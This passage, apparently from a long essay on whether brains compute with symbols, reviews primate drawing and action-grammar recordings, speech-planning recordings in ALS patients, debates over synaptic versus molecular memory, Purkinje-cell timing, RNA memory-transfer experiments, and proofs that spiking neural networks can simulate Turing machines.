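While a monkey waited to draw, activity in this area depended on which stroke it was about to make but very little on where. One unit fired fastest before a rotated L, wherever it was on the screen. A decoder trained on shapes in one location could identify the planned stroke in others. In part of the prefrontal cortex, activity depended on the location but hardly at all on the stroke.

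When the figure was halfway between two shapes, activity in the ventral premotor cortex moved toward one of two states, depending on which stroke the monkey went on to draw, even though the picture was the same. The two states took longer to separate for these figures than for clear ones, and the monkeys took longer to start drawing.

To test recombination, the team compared activity in the half second before the monkey drew a shape alone with activity in the half second before it drew the same shape as part of a character. Activity was similar in the ventral premotor cortex but differed in the pre-supplementary motor area, which is involved in ordering actions.

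The team checked whether these patterns reflected what the monkey was looking at or how its finger was moving. When several separate shapes were on the screen, the monkey looked from one to another, but the activity matched the stroke it would draw first, not the shape it was looking at. For strokes left out when fitting the model, the finger's speed and direction predicted some of the activity in the primary motor cortex but not in the ventral premotor cortex.

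Charlie Wilson, a neuroscientist in Lyon who was not involved in the study, was surprised that the activity was so specific to this area, because earlier work had linked abstract rules to the prefrontal cortex. He says in Schenkman (2026), *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, that plenty of behavioural evidence for recombination already existed, and that the interesting step is toward a neural basis for it.

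"Only one area" means only one of the eight patches of frontal cortex that the electrodes reached. The team didn't record from the parietal or temporal cortex, or from deeper structures such as the striatum, which also helps to select actions. It recorded an average of only 34 units in one monkey's ventral premotor cortex and 71 in the other's, and one prefrontal array in the second monkey failed. The team has good evidence for the ventral premotor cortex but weaker evidence against other areas.

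### Was it really recombination?

A public review of an earlier draft, posted on PREreview in September 2025, raised two objections. One was that the way the team simplified the data could have removed activity related to location. Before comparing patterns, the team reduced each area's activity to the eight directions in the population space along which activity varied most. For the test of invariance, the team first averaged over locations and sizes, so these directions were the ones that best distinguished the strokes.

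The published paper describes the same procedure, so the objection still partly holds. The result shows that the ventral premotor cortex has a subspace in which each stroke produces much the same activity wherever it is drawn, not that location has no effect on the area's activity as a whole. Such a subspace is enough for a symbol, because the receiving neurons could respond only to activity in it. The same procedure left plenty of location-related activity in the prefrontal cortex, so it doesn't remove such activity automatically. The test of recombination chose its directions using the stroke and the task together, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

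The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a monkey could draw a new character by looking for a familiar shape, drawing it, looking at what was left, and repeating this until nothing remained. It would then be performing a series of familiar actions without representing how they fit together. The recordings can't rule this out because the comparison used only activity from the moment before each stroke. Schenkman describes the patterns for simple shapes as recurring "in concert" when a monkey draws a complex one, but the study tested each stroke separately. The monkeys could also always see the figure, so they didn't have to hold a whole sequence in memory as Xie's monkeys did.

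The recombination test also included only strokes that closely matched a practised one. It therefore shows that the area enters a similar state before the same movement in different settings. This is consistent with an action symbol, but also with a well-learned plan for one particular movement. The results for location and size show that the plan is fairly abstract. Having the monkeys draw with the right hand would be a stronger test, since both used only the left.

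The difference between a plan and a symbol may be smaller than it seems. A pattern that stands for "draw a circle", and leads the monkey to draw one, is close to an expression that a system can interpret in Newell and Simon's sense. But a pattern tied to a movement is much more limited than a symbol that could stand for anything, so the press release goes too far when it calls these patterns the basic units of thought. Tian and colleagues are more careful. They grant that symbols in animals may lack three things found in human language and mathematics:

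- Reversible reference. A child who learns that a picture of a dog goes with the word "dog" can also go from the word to the picture.
- Higher-order relations. These are relations between relations, as when someone notices that a puppy is to a dog as a kitten is to a cat.
- Recursive syntax. A rule can apply to its own results, so that one sentence can sit inside another.

### Rules for the order of strokes

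In *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex*, a preprint posted in January 2026, the same team studied monkeys that had learned a rule about the order of their strokes. Monkeys that only drew whatever was left would not need such a rule. The preprint describes the rule as AⁿBᵐCᵏ, meaning every shape of one kind, then every shape of a second kind, then every shape of a third. For a figure with three circles, one line and two chevrons, a correct order would be circle, circle, circle, line, chevron, chevron.

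The monkeys followed the rule on their first attempt at new figures, including harder ones. An earlier conference abstract, Tian, Garzón and colleagues (2025), *Neural Substrates of a Symbolic Action Grammar in Primate Frontal Cortex*, reports that monkeys trained on figures with at most two lines or circles could extend such rules to figures with up to four, so they can't have memorised the longer sequences.

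This time the strongest signals were in the pre-supplementary motor area. Its activity reflected which kind of shape the monkey was drawing, how many of that kind it had drawn so far, and the shape's role in the order. The signal for the role "first kind" didn't depend on whether the first kind was a circle or a line. This is a form of role-filler independence, one of the six marks of a language of thought.

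The preprint suggests that the area may run something like a for-loop, which in a computer program repeats a step a set number of times and then moves on. This is possible, but the rule doesn't require counting. A monkey tracing a figure can see what remains, so it could draw a circle if there is one left and otherwise go on to the lines. A finite state machine with three states, one for each kind of shape, could do this. A harder rule would require as many lines as circles, with no figure to look at. No machine with a fixed number of states can follow that rule for every number of circles, so a monkey that learned it would be better evidence of the kind of memory that recursive syntax requires.

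Even if the monkeys do count, they may not use digits. In *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial neural network on a version of the rule with two kinds of shape, A and B. Before the network began a sequence, its activity moved to a point in its population space. The point's position along one direction gave the number of As, and its position along a perpendicular direction gave the number of Bs. The network drew the As by moving along a path for that shape, then switched to the path for B without losing the number of Bs, and drew those. For sequences longer than those in training, it started further out.

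Liu and colleagues call this a neural implementation of a symbolic algorithm, but the counts are analog in Maley's sense because a larger number corresponds to a greater distance. Whether the mechanism is called symbolic doesn't affect how well the network's behaviour fits the rule. The network also yields specific predictions about monkeys, and recordings from the pre-supplementary motor area could test whether the animals' planning activity has this arrangement.

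Monkeys may also use order much less than people do. In "book a place" and "place a book", word order shows which word is the noun. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* looked for a similar effect with ambiguous shapes and found no evidence of it in two macaques and a language-trained bonobo. With only three animals, this is weak evidence that they can't do it, but following a rule to produce a sequence differs from using order to interpret one.

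### Parts shared between tasks

Besides movements such as strokes, a brain might also reuse the steps of a decision. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks with overlapping parts. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking at one of four corners of the screen.

| Task | What mattered | Where to look |
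|---|---|---|
| Shape task | "Bunny" or "tee" shape | Upper left for bunny, lower right for tee |
| Colour task | Red or green | Upper right for red, lower left for green |
| Mixed task | Red or green | Lower right for red, upper left for green |

The mixed task combines the judgement from the colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. If the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, it should represent colour the same way in the mixed task as in the colour task, and eye movements the same way as in the shape task.

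The team recorded 1,081 neurons in five areas, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In that area, a decoder trained to tell red from green in the colour task also worked in the mixed task, although the same colour called for a different eye movement. A decoder for eye movements trained on the shape task also worked in the mixed task. Information about colour appeared in its shared subspace about 63 milliseconds before information about the eye movement appeared in the shared subspace for eye movements.

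The colour signal also predicted the later movement signal from trial to trial. In the mixed task, it predicted movement only along the diagonal used in that task, and in the colour task, only along the other diagonal. The brain therefore seems to send the same colour information to different places depending on the task. The rewriting machine needs similar control to send each result to the right box.

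The monkeys had practised all three tasks, so the experiment shows that the brain reuses parts but not that it can combine them in a new way. Experiments with people provide some evidence that it can. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes a task in which people correctly follow new combinations of familiar rules on the first trial. Decoders trained on brain scans from familiar combinations could identify the same parts in new ones. But brain scans are far too coarse to show whether the same neurons are involved.

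Reuse also varied between areas. The team found a shared representation of eye movements in every area it recorded. For colour, the sharing was weaker and later in three of the other areas, and the team found none in the striatum. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports a related difference for a subspace that holds information in memory. Greater overlap between uses of this subspace went with better performance in the medial prefrontal cortex but not in the posterior parietal cortex. This suggests that some reuse helps behaviour, although overlap and performance could both depend on attention.

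### Planning a word

People form new words from a few dozen sounds. Because they plan several sounds ahead, speech can provide evidence about whole combinations that the drawing task could not. In the preprint *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in the premotor cortex of two people whose speech was severely impaired by ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The participants heard nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", waited for a signal and then tried to say them.

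During the wait, activity reflected all three consonants and not just the first. A simple sum described much of it:

activity = v₁(first consonant) + v₂(second consonant) + v₃(third consonant)

Each v is a pattern for one consonant in one position. With four consonants and three positions there are 64 possible words, but the formula needs only 12 patterns. In the area where it fit best, the formula explained 57% of the variation in average activity and 13% of the variation between single trials. The rest could be noise, or it could include activity specific to particular combinations.

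The patterns for different positions overlapped, unlike the nearly separate planes in Xie's monkeys. A decoder trained on the third consonant could also partly identify the second. Overlapping patterns can still keep track of order if the positions differ in strength. Suppose K adds 2 to the activity when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, while N subtracts the same amounts. The sequence KN then raises activity by 1, and NK lowers it by 1.

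| Sequence | Sum |
|---|---|
| K, K | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| K, N | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| N, K | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| N, N | −2 − 1 = −3 |

The four sequences have different sums, although both positions use the same direction. The first consonant is K whenever the sum is positive. No single threshold identifies the second, because it alternates between K and N from one line of the table to the next. A reader would have to identify the first consonant, subtract its contribution and check what was left. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues suggest a two-stage method like this for decoding their recordings. They also point out that later sounds have weaker signals and would eventually disappear in the noise.

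The brain also seems to plan in larger units than sounds. When one participant prepared to say three real words in various orders, such as "clouds vanish abruptly", activity reliably reflected only the first word. In another experiment, the participant prepared the same four syllables as either one long word or two short ones. The later consonants were harder to decode when they belonged to a second word. A fixed limit on the number of sounds wouldn't produce this difference, so the plan must depend on how the sounds are grouped. It is also possible that people with ALS pause for longer between words and therefore plan each one separately.

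Decoders trained while the participants listened to a word also worked while they waited and while they tried to say it, so some of the representation stayed the same throughout. The monkey drawing study did not test this kind of invariance, although the participants in the speech study may have begun planning as they listened. The speech study used only a few very different consonants and nothing partway between them, so it leaves open whether the units are sharply distinct, and the drawing study has better evidence for that. The speech study does have better evidence that a brain combines units into a whole before it acts.

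### Sharp categories from graded firing

Graded activity can produce sharp categories, and Tian and colleagues suggest that it does so through competition in the drawing task. In a hypothetical example, two groups of neurons, one for the U and one for the circle, inhibit each other so that the difference between their firing rates doubles at every step. Their rates always add up to 40 spikes a second, and neither can fall below zero.

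| Step | Clear U: U group, circle group | Ambiguous figure: U group, circle group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 10 | 21, 19 |
| 1 | 40, 0 | 22, 18 |
| 2 | 40, 0 | 24, 16 |
| 3 | 40, 0 | 28, 12 |
| 4 | 40, 0 | 36, 4 |
| 5 | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |

Both figures end in the same state, but the ambiguous one takes five steps instead of one. This matches the monkeys' slower start and the slower separation in their brains. If a little noise had changed the ambiguous starting rates to 19 and 21, the circle would have won, which would explain why the same picture led to different drawings.

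Competition of this kind pushes neural activity into distinct states, much as a logic gate pushes a noisy voltage to high or low. This weakens the argument that graded firing can't support discrete symbols. But a digital code in Piccinini's sense also requires ordered strings, and receiving neurons that ignore any variation left within each state. If the activity before drawing a slightly wide circle differed consistently from the activity before drawing a narrow one, and the difference affected the drawing, the states would be categories that also carry analog detail.

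The recordings don't show how distinct the neural states are. Alignment scores for neural activity ranged from around 0.4 to 0.6, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for the drawings. Noise alone could cause the narrower neural range. Suppose two trials with the same stroke are typically 10 units apart because of random variation, and the true patterns for the two strokes are 11 units apart. Trials with different strokes would then be about √(10² + 11²) ≈ 15 units apart, and the score would be 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.4 even if the underlying states were distinct. Recording more neurons at once would make it easier to distinguish two noisy states from a continuous range.

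### Changing one stroke

These studies all found activity that accompanies a unit, but none changed the activity to see whether the unit changed too. If a pattern in the ventral premotor cortex is the monkey's symbol for a circle, disrupting it should impair circles in every figure, location and size without affecting lines and chevrons. Switching off the whole area would be too crude, since it would probably affect every stroke. Silencing individual neurons might not work either if the same neurons take part in the patterns for several strokes.

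Ambiguous figures offer a way around this. When a monkey is equally likely to draw a U or a circle, experimenters could use electrical stimulation or light to push the activity slightly toward the state for the circle. If the states are discrete and control the drawing, the monkey should draw an ordinary circle more often, with its usual stroke. If it draws something between a U and a circle, the activity specifies the movement on a continuous scale. If the drawing doesn't change, the area may only reflect a decision made elsewhere, or the stimulation may have been too weak.

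The same method could test whether a monkey plans several strokes together. The experimenters would push the activity toward "circle" before the monkey started a character and see whether only the next stroke changed or only a later one. A change in only a later stroke would be strong evidence that the monkey had a plan with separate parts, because a monkey that chose each stroke as it went along would not have planned the later stroke yet.

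## Storing and retrieving symbols

The monkeys in the drawing experiments could always see the figure they were copying, so they had little to remember. A symbol system also has to store symbols and retrieve them later, as the rewriting machine does when it uses "bites" to look up "bitten". The cognitive psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam King argued in *Memory and the computational brain* (2009) that brains must have a memory much like a computer's, and that synapses are the wrong place to look for it.

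### An ant's way home

A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs home in a nearly straight line, although it never took that route on the way out. To do this, it must keep track of its position relative to the nest. For example, it might walk 14 metres east, 28 metres north and then 20 metres in a direction between north and east.

| Leg | Change east | Change north | Total east | Total north |
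|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m east | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 28 m north | 0 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 m at 37° north of east | 16 | 12 | 30 | 40 |

The nest is now 30 metres west and 40 metres south, so the distance home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, in a direction about 53 degrees south of west. The ant needs to store only two totals, however many stretches it walks, but it must keep reading the old totals, adding to them and storing the results in their place.

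Suppose an animal has found food at (30, 40) and at (−10, 20). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives the direct route from the first place to the second, 40 metres west and 20 metres south. With 20 such places in memory, the animal would need to store 40 numbers and could then work out any of 380 routes. To do these sums in advance, it would have to work out every route, because it wouldn't know which one it was going to need.

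Some animals seem to combine stored quantities like this. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes pigeons that learned the fixed arrangement of two landmarks, A and B, and then learned where food was relative to A. When they later saw B, they searched in the right place. The pigeons may have used a mental map rather than coordinates, but the map would still have to preserve the distances.

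Animals do something similar with time. In a 1995 experiment by Cole and colleagues, animals learned that an outcome came five seconds after a cue ended. They then learned that a second cue followed the first. They responded more strongly to the second cue, although only the first had ever come before the outcome. This makes sense if they had stored the delay and worked out that the second cue was closer in time to the outcome.

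### The argument against synapses

Gallistel and King's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Animals store quantities such as distances and durations, and later combine them in ways they couldn't have prepared for.
2. A brain can't compute with a quantity unless its memory holds that quantity in a form the computing machinery can read.
3. It therefore needs a memory that it can write to and read from.
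4. Changes in the strength of synapses don't provide one.
5. The memory must be somewhere else, most likely in molecules inside neurons.

Gallistel's symbols are mainly numbers, so a memory that satisfied this argument might still hold nothing like a sentence.

The fourth step is the controversial one. In a hypothetical synapse, strength equals the number of times two events have occurred together divided by the delay between them in seconds. Twenty pairings with a 2-second delay give a strength of 10, and so do forty pairings with a 4-second delay. The delay has affected the synapse, but no other neuron could recover the delay from the strength. The blog post *Where in the brain does symbolic computation reside?* (2015) quotes Gallistel's challenge to ask any neuroscientist "how the brain could write a number into a synapse", and then how it would add the numbers in two synapses.

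According to the post, brains don't need to store and retrieve symbols, because symbol processing begins with language and arithmetic takes years of practice. That is fair for sums with numerals, but pigeons combine distances without being taught arithmetic.

A better answer is that the brain could write a number into many synapses at once. Suppose that some neurons stand for a particular feeding site and others each fire at a particular distance from the nest. When the animal finds food at the site, 50 metres from the nest, the synapses from the "site" neurons to the "50 metres" neurons grow stronger. Later, activating the "site" neurons makes the "50 metres" neurons fire, and other circuits can use their activity in a calculation. The brain never has to add two synapses together, just as a computer copies numbers from memory into the processor's registers before adding them.

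This answer does not yet explain how one experience could store the number, or how the number would survive later learning. Gershman points out that in some models of the hippocampus, learning a new goal quickly overwrites the map to the old one. A later model avoids this, but only by assuming that the memory of each goal is stored somewhere else.

In *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind* (2018), Gallistel agrees with critics of the language of thought that if memories are changes in synapses, the brain contains no symbols. He concludes that the synaptic theory is wrong, but someone more confident in that theory could use the same reasoning to reject symbols. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical Brains Blog review of Gallistel and King's book, argues that we don't have to choose between synapses and symbols. It accuses them of attacking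 a straw man, because most cognitive neuroscientists already accept representations and the mechanisms they study may be powerful enough.

### What activity and synapses can hold

Neurons can hold information by continuing to fire. In an attractor network, the connections make certain patterns of activity sustain themselves. For instance, the active neurons might form a bump on a ring, with the bump's position representing a direction. Input moves the bump around the ring, and the bump stays in place when the input stops.

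A network like this could keep the ant's running totals, because its value is easy to change and other neurons can read it immediately. But random firing also moves the bump. If these movements are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so an error of 1 degree after a second would become 10 degrees after 100 seconds and 60 degrees after an hour. The value is also lost if the activity stops.

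Gallistel and King's book considers a neural network that navigates in roughly this way, using loops of activity as its memory and look-up tables for its arithmetic. The tables grow quickly as the range of numbers increases, and one that adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 already needs 10,000 entries.

Patterns stored in synapses last longer than patterns of neural activity. A network of synapses retrieves a stored pattern when it receives part of that pattern or something associated with it, whereas a computer retrieves an item by its location in memory. Retrieval by association is enough to get from "bites" to "bitten".

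| Store | How long it lasts | What it accepts | How the brain gets the content back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained activity | While the firing continues | New values at once, but only of the kind the network is built for | Other neurons receive the spikes |
| Synapses | Hours to years | Associations, sometimes after one experience | A cue reactivates the pattern |
| Computer memory | Until something overwrites it | Any content at any location | The processor names the location |

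Synapses could imitate the last row if some neurons stood for "box 3" and the brain could quickly link them to any word. To reuse the box, the brain would have to break the old link as quickly as it made the new one. Piccinini argues that no known neural memory works like this. Typical groups of neurons can store only the kind of information that suits their connections, and the same neurons also process it.

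Timing is another difficulty. In the standard experiments, a synapse changes only if the two neurons fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Yet rats can learn to avoid a saccharin drink when something else, such as a dose of X-rays, makes them ill up to 12 hours later. A lasting trace could connect the two events, and for delays of up to three hours, this kind of learning depends on a sustained chemical change to an enzyme in the cortex. But the synapses would still need a way to link the illness to the drink and not to everything that happened in between.

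Synapses are also unstable. Most excitatory synapses sit on tiny protrusions called spines, and Gershman cites findings that most spines in the auditory cortex are replaced within three weeks. This turnover may contribute to representational drift. Memories could still survive if the brain spreads each one over many synapses or repairs it by reactivating it, and Gershman considers ordinary synaptic instability a solvable problem.

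### A timer inside a neuron

The best evidence that a single neuron can store a quantity comes from the cerebellum. If a tone always comes 300 milliseconds before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, normally fire about 40 to 80 times a second, which suppresses the blink. After training, the cells that control the eyelid briefly stop firing at the right moment, which allows the animal to blink.

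In the standard explanation, the Purkinje cell doesn't need to store the interval between the tone and the puff. Small neurons called granule cells become active at different times after the tone. The puff sends a signal along another route, the climbing fibre, and this signal weakens the Purkinje cell's synapses with the granule cells that were active just before it. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell receives less excitation when those granule cells become active, so it pauses.

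In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson and his colleagues tested this explanation by removing the differences in timing. In ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected, they stimulated the same granule-cell axons every 10 milliseconds for 200 to 800 milliseconds, instead of playing a tone, and then stimulated the climbing fibre. Since all these axons were active throughout, weakening their synapses couldn't set the time of the pause. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time.

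According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, Purkinje cells were most strongly suppressed about 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due, whatever interval they had learned. This timing persisted when researchers blocked input from nearby inhibitory neurons. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* reports that the learned pause stayed the same when the signal that set it off lasted anywhere from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds, so that signal seems only to trigger the pause.

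In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) looked at individual trials instead of averages. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) The pause was a single unusually long gap between spikes. It started and ended later when the cell had learned a longer interval, but on a given trial, a late start didn't predict a late end. The team concluded that the cell reads its stored duration twice, once to start the pause and once to end it. Two separate timers, each adjusted during training, would also produce this result.

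This is good evidence that a Purkinje cell can learn a duration without a timed pattern of input, but it is a long way from addressable memory. Gallistel's team recorded ten cells during training, with a trial every 15 seconds. Training continued for up to four hours, until a pause was clear. One cell showed a pause only after about 250 trials. A Purkinje cell can learn more than one interval, but nobody has shown another neuron retrieving one of those intervals and adding it to something else.

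A memory stored inside the cell could still be at the synapse. Blocking a particular receptor at the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells prevents the pause, and *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* models the stored duration as a chemical change within each synapse. Such a change would contradict the view that a synapse stores only its strength.

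The ferret experiments also don't show how the cerebellum normally keeps time. A 2026 review, *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, still includes granule-cell patterns among the likely mechanisms. In *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and concluded that no single mechanism explains the learning. Only three of the studies both interfered with Purkinje cells and measured them directly. Johansson, a leading advocate of the cell's internal timer, co-wrote the review and now expects synapses and the wider circuit to contribute too.

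### Memories that outlast their synapses

Other evidence for storage inside cells comes from memories that survive damage to synapses. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave rodents a drug that stopped the relevant synapses from strengthening and prevented the animals from remembering a frightening place. When the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning, the animals showed fear. The memory had therefore survived in some form, though it could have been stored in the pattern of connections rather than inside the cells.

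One dramatic claim is that molecules can carry a memory from one animal to another. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, studied a sea slug that pulls in its siphon, a small spout, when touched. They gave some slugs repeated electric shocks to the tail over two days, which made them keep the siphon in for much longer after a light touch. They extracted RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, from these slugs' nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. Each injection combined RNA from four or five donors. The researcher who tested the animals didn't know which treatment each had received.

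| Group | Number of slugs | Average withdrawal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked donors | 34 | 56.4 |
| Unshocked donors | 31 | 1.2 |
| Received RNA from shocked slugs | 7 | 38.0 |
| Received RNA from unshocked slugs | 7 | 5.4 |
| Received RNA from shocked slugs and a drug that blocks DNA methylation | 7 | 1.4 |

DNA methylation attaches chemical tags to DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. Blocking it also prevents ordinary sensitisation in these slugs, which suggests that the RNA and the shocks act in a similar way. Like shocks, RNA from shocked slugs made sensory neurons in a dish more excitable, but not motor neurons. The RNA didn't significantly change the average strength of synapses, although 5 of the 32 treated synapses became much stronger.

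A 2019 review, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, called this the strongest challenge yet to the synaptic theory. The groups were small, however, and most neuroscientists stopped believing similar claims from the 1960s. Researchers had reported that flatworms acquired memories by eating trained flatworms, and that rats acquired them from injections of RNA. Gershman cites a 1971 count in which about half of the rodent studies found an effect. He thinks neuroscientists dismissed the flatworm work too quickly, since only one of the few published attempts to repeat it failed.

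A 2021 study of nematode worms identified a clearer mechanism. Worms that had learned to avoid a harmful bacterium passed the avoidance on to worms that ate their remains, and the researchers traced the effect to one small RNA packed inside virus-like particles.

If these results are right, RNA can change behaviour in ways that resemble learning. But the sensitised slugs had learned only to react more strongly. An injection that made their sensory neurons more excitable could produce the same effect without containing a record of anything, much as caffeine can make a person jumpy without a memory of being startled. The experiment doesn't show that RNA can store a distance or a duration.

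### Computing with RNA

RNA could in principle store symbols very well. It is a chain of four kinds of base, usually written A, C, G and U, so it is a string of discrete symbols. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Gallistel proposes that the brain stores numbers in molecules like RNA or DNA.

*An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) showed that RNA could also do the computing. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. It therefore needs a memory that can grow as it works. A strand of RNA can provide this by adding bases, while a network with a fixed number of neurons can't easily expand its memory.

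The proof uses combinatory logic, a mathematical system from the 1920s. A program in this system is a string in which certain letters are instructions to rearrange whatever follows them. Four letters are enough for universal computation. In the examples below, "bites dog man" means that the dog bites the man.

| Letter | Rule | Example | Operation on RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Kxy → x | K dog man → dog | Delete a segment |
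| C | Cxyz → xzy | C bites dog man → bites man dog | Swap two segments |
| W | Wxy → xyy | W bites dog → bites dog dog | Copy a segment |
| B | Bxyz → x(yz) | B not barks dog → not (barks dog) | Group two segments |

Each letter would correspond to a short sequence of bases. A separate enzyme would recognise each sequence and make the change, without needing a central controller.

The parentheses are the hard part because an enzyme that deletes "(barks dog)" has to find the matching parenthesis, which seems to require counting when parentheses are nested. Akhlaghpour's solution relies on how RNA folds. A pairs with U, and G pairs with C, so a strand that contains GGCA and later UGCC can bend back on itself until the two stretches stick together. If GGCA is the opening parenthesis and UGCC the closing one, folding brings the two ends of the group side by side. An enzyme can then cut there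 and remove the whole group, however much the group contains.

Folding and pairing could also provide almost exactly the kind of addressable memory that Gallistel and King were looking for. One strand would begin with a sequence that serves as an address, followed by the stored content. Another strand would contain the matching sequence wherever that content should go. The two strands would stick together, and one cut and two joins would insert the content there.

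Cells already do some of what the scheme requires. They routinely cut segments out of RNA and occasionally reorder segments. Copying RNA directly from RNA is less common, so Akhlaghpour also describes a version that makes the copies from DNA. But nobody has observed cells inserting the paired stretches that would serve as parentheses, and the enzymes that would read the letters are hypothetical.

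The proof therefore shows only that living cells could compute this way, not that they do. Akhlaghpour argues that evolution would probably have found something so useful and so easy to build. That is a reason to look for it, but animals have finite lives and problems, and may do well enough without a universal computer. Copying RNA also seems far too slow for composing a sentence, because the enzymes that make it add only some tens of bases a second, and a segment of 1,000 bases would take many seconds.

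### Getting from molecules to spikes

Molecules and synapses could both store memories. Gershman proposes that molecules inside neurons store a model of how the world produces what an animal observes, while synapses store a quick way to infer the causes of those observations.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. These figures are the kind of fact that would be stored in molecules. Someone who sees wet grass needs to know how likely it is that it rained, which is

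(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Working out which causes are present is easy with one possible cause, but 30 causes that could each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. Gershman suggests that the brain avoids this calculation by training its synapses to give approximately the right answer straight away.

In Gershman's theory, damage to synapses would stop an animal from using a memory without erasing it. This fits a finding in sea slugs that had lost their sensitisation and the accompanying synaptic changes after a drug treatment. A little extra training restored the sensitisation, but the same training did not sensitise slugs that had never learned it. The theory also gives synapses a substantial role, which Gallistel's doesn't. But the stored facts are quantities that can vary by degrees, and they need not be symbols that combine by rule.

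Piccinini doubts that synapses alone explain memory and accepts that RNA has a digital structure. He suggests that molecules might record which genes a neuron should use, or which other neurons it should connect to. The molecules would then help maintain the brain's circuits, and thinking would still take place in those circuits. James (2022) likewise argues in *Are Numerical Symbols Fundamental to Neural Computation?* that contemporary neuroscience undermines Gallistel's case for numbers stored in molecules.

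Piccinini adds that even if neurons contained tiny digital computers, this would not really support the classical language of thought. Neurons affect one another and the muscles mainly through spikes, so the computers' results would have to become spike trains, which aren't digital. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a music player's memory is digital even though the player sends a continuously varying signal to its loudspeaker.

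Spikes would matter more if a train of thought had to pass from one neuron to another, with each neuron storing what it received. Suppose a neuron sends one of five words by firing at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 spikes a second. If the receiver misreads the rate by 5 spikes a second, it can still pick the nearest word and store it correctly. But if the message is a distance between 0 and 100 metres, sent at one spike a second per metre, the same error makes the stored distance wrong by 5 metres, and errors can accumulate with each step. Molecular memory might therefore work better for a small vocabulary than for the numbers that led Gallistel to propose it.

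## Symbolic programs run in simulated neurons

A brain that computed with symbols would need copying, binding, memory and control to work together. Most experiments study these one at a time, but a simulation can combine them. If a network of model neurons runs a symbolic program, then units of that kind can compute with symbols. How far this result applies to brains depends on what the designers assumed, because a simulated neuron can easily be made more precise than a living one or given connections that no brain has.

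McCulloch and Pitts used logic gates to show that highly simplified neurons could do symbolic computation. Later researchers have studied whether neurons that are sensitive to spike timing, make mistakes, or learn can do it too.

### Storing a tape as a delay

*Lower Bounds for the Computational Power of Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1996) proved that a finite network of spiking neurons can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and a fixed number of neurons must store its contents. Maass split the tape at the point where the machine is reading and stored each half as a delay between the spikes of two regularly firing neurons.

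Suppose a 1 in the first bit adds 0.5 milliseconds to a delay, a 1 in the second adds 0.25, a 1 in the third adds 0.125, and so on. The bits 101 then correspond to a delay of 0.625 milliseconds. To read the first bit, the network checks whether the delay is at least 0.5. It is, so the bit is 1. The network subtracts 0.5 and doubles the remaining 0.125 to get 0.25, which stands for 01, the rest of the tape. To write a bit, it halves the delay, then adds 0.5 if the bit is 1. Small circuits do the comparing, halving and doubling, and each step of the Turing machine takes at most a fixed number of spikes, however long the tape is.

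The twentieth bit would change the delay by only about a nanosecond. Maass calls unlimited timing precision "not biologically realistic" and shows that if neurons can fire only at regular ticks, each extra square of tape requires the ticks to be about half as far apart. With ticks 10 microseconds apart, about the smallest difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears that people can detect, the delay in the example could hold six bits.

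The proof also assumes that neurons have no noise, that the designer can choose the delays and strengths of the connections, and that a pacemaker sends a common beat to the whole network. If a connection's strength can be any real number, the network can compute functions that no computer can, because one connection can hold an infinite table of answers. That is a good reason not to take the result as a description of biology. Later writers usually state the condition. *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), for example, says that its networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can "when provided the necessary resources".

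Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any reasonable kind of analog noise, however slight, reduces such a network from this unlimited power to that of a finite state machine. Maass showed in *On the Computational Power of Noisy Spiking Neurons* that unreliable neurons can still reach that level if each unit is replaced with a pool of neurons. The pool signals 1 if at least a certain fraction of its neurons fire within a time window, and 0 if hardly any do. With large enough pools, the network can imitate any finite state machine as reliably as desired, for a computation of any given length. With realistic delays, each logic gate would take up to 25 milliseconds.

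This does little to weaken symbolic theories, since desktop computers are finite too. The theories require a machine with a useful internal organisation, and proofs about computing power provide almost no information about how a machine is organised.

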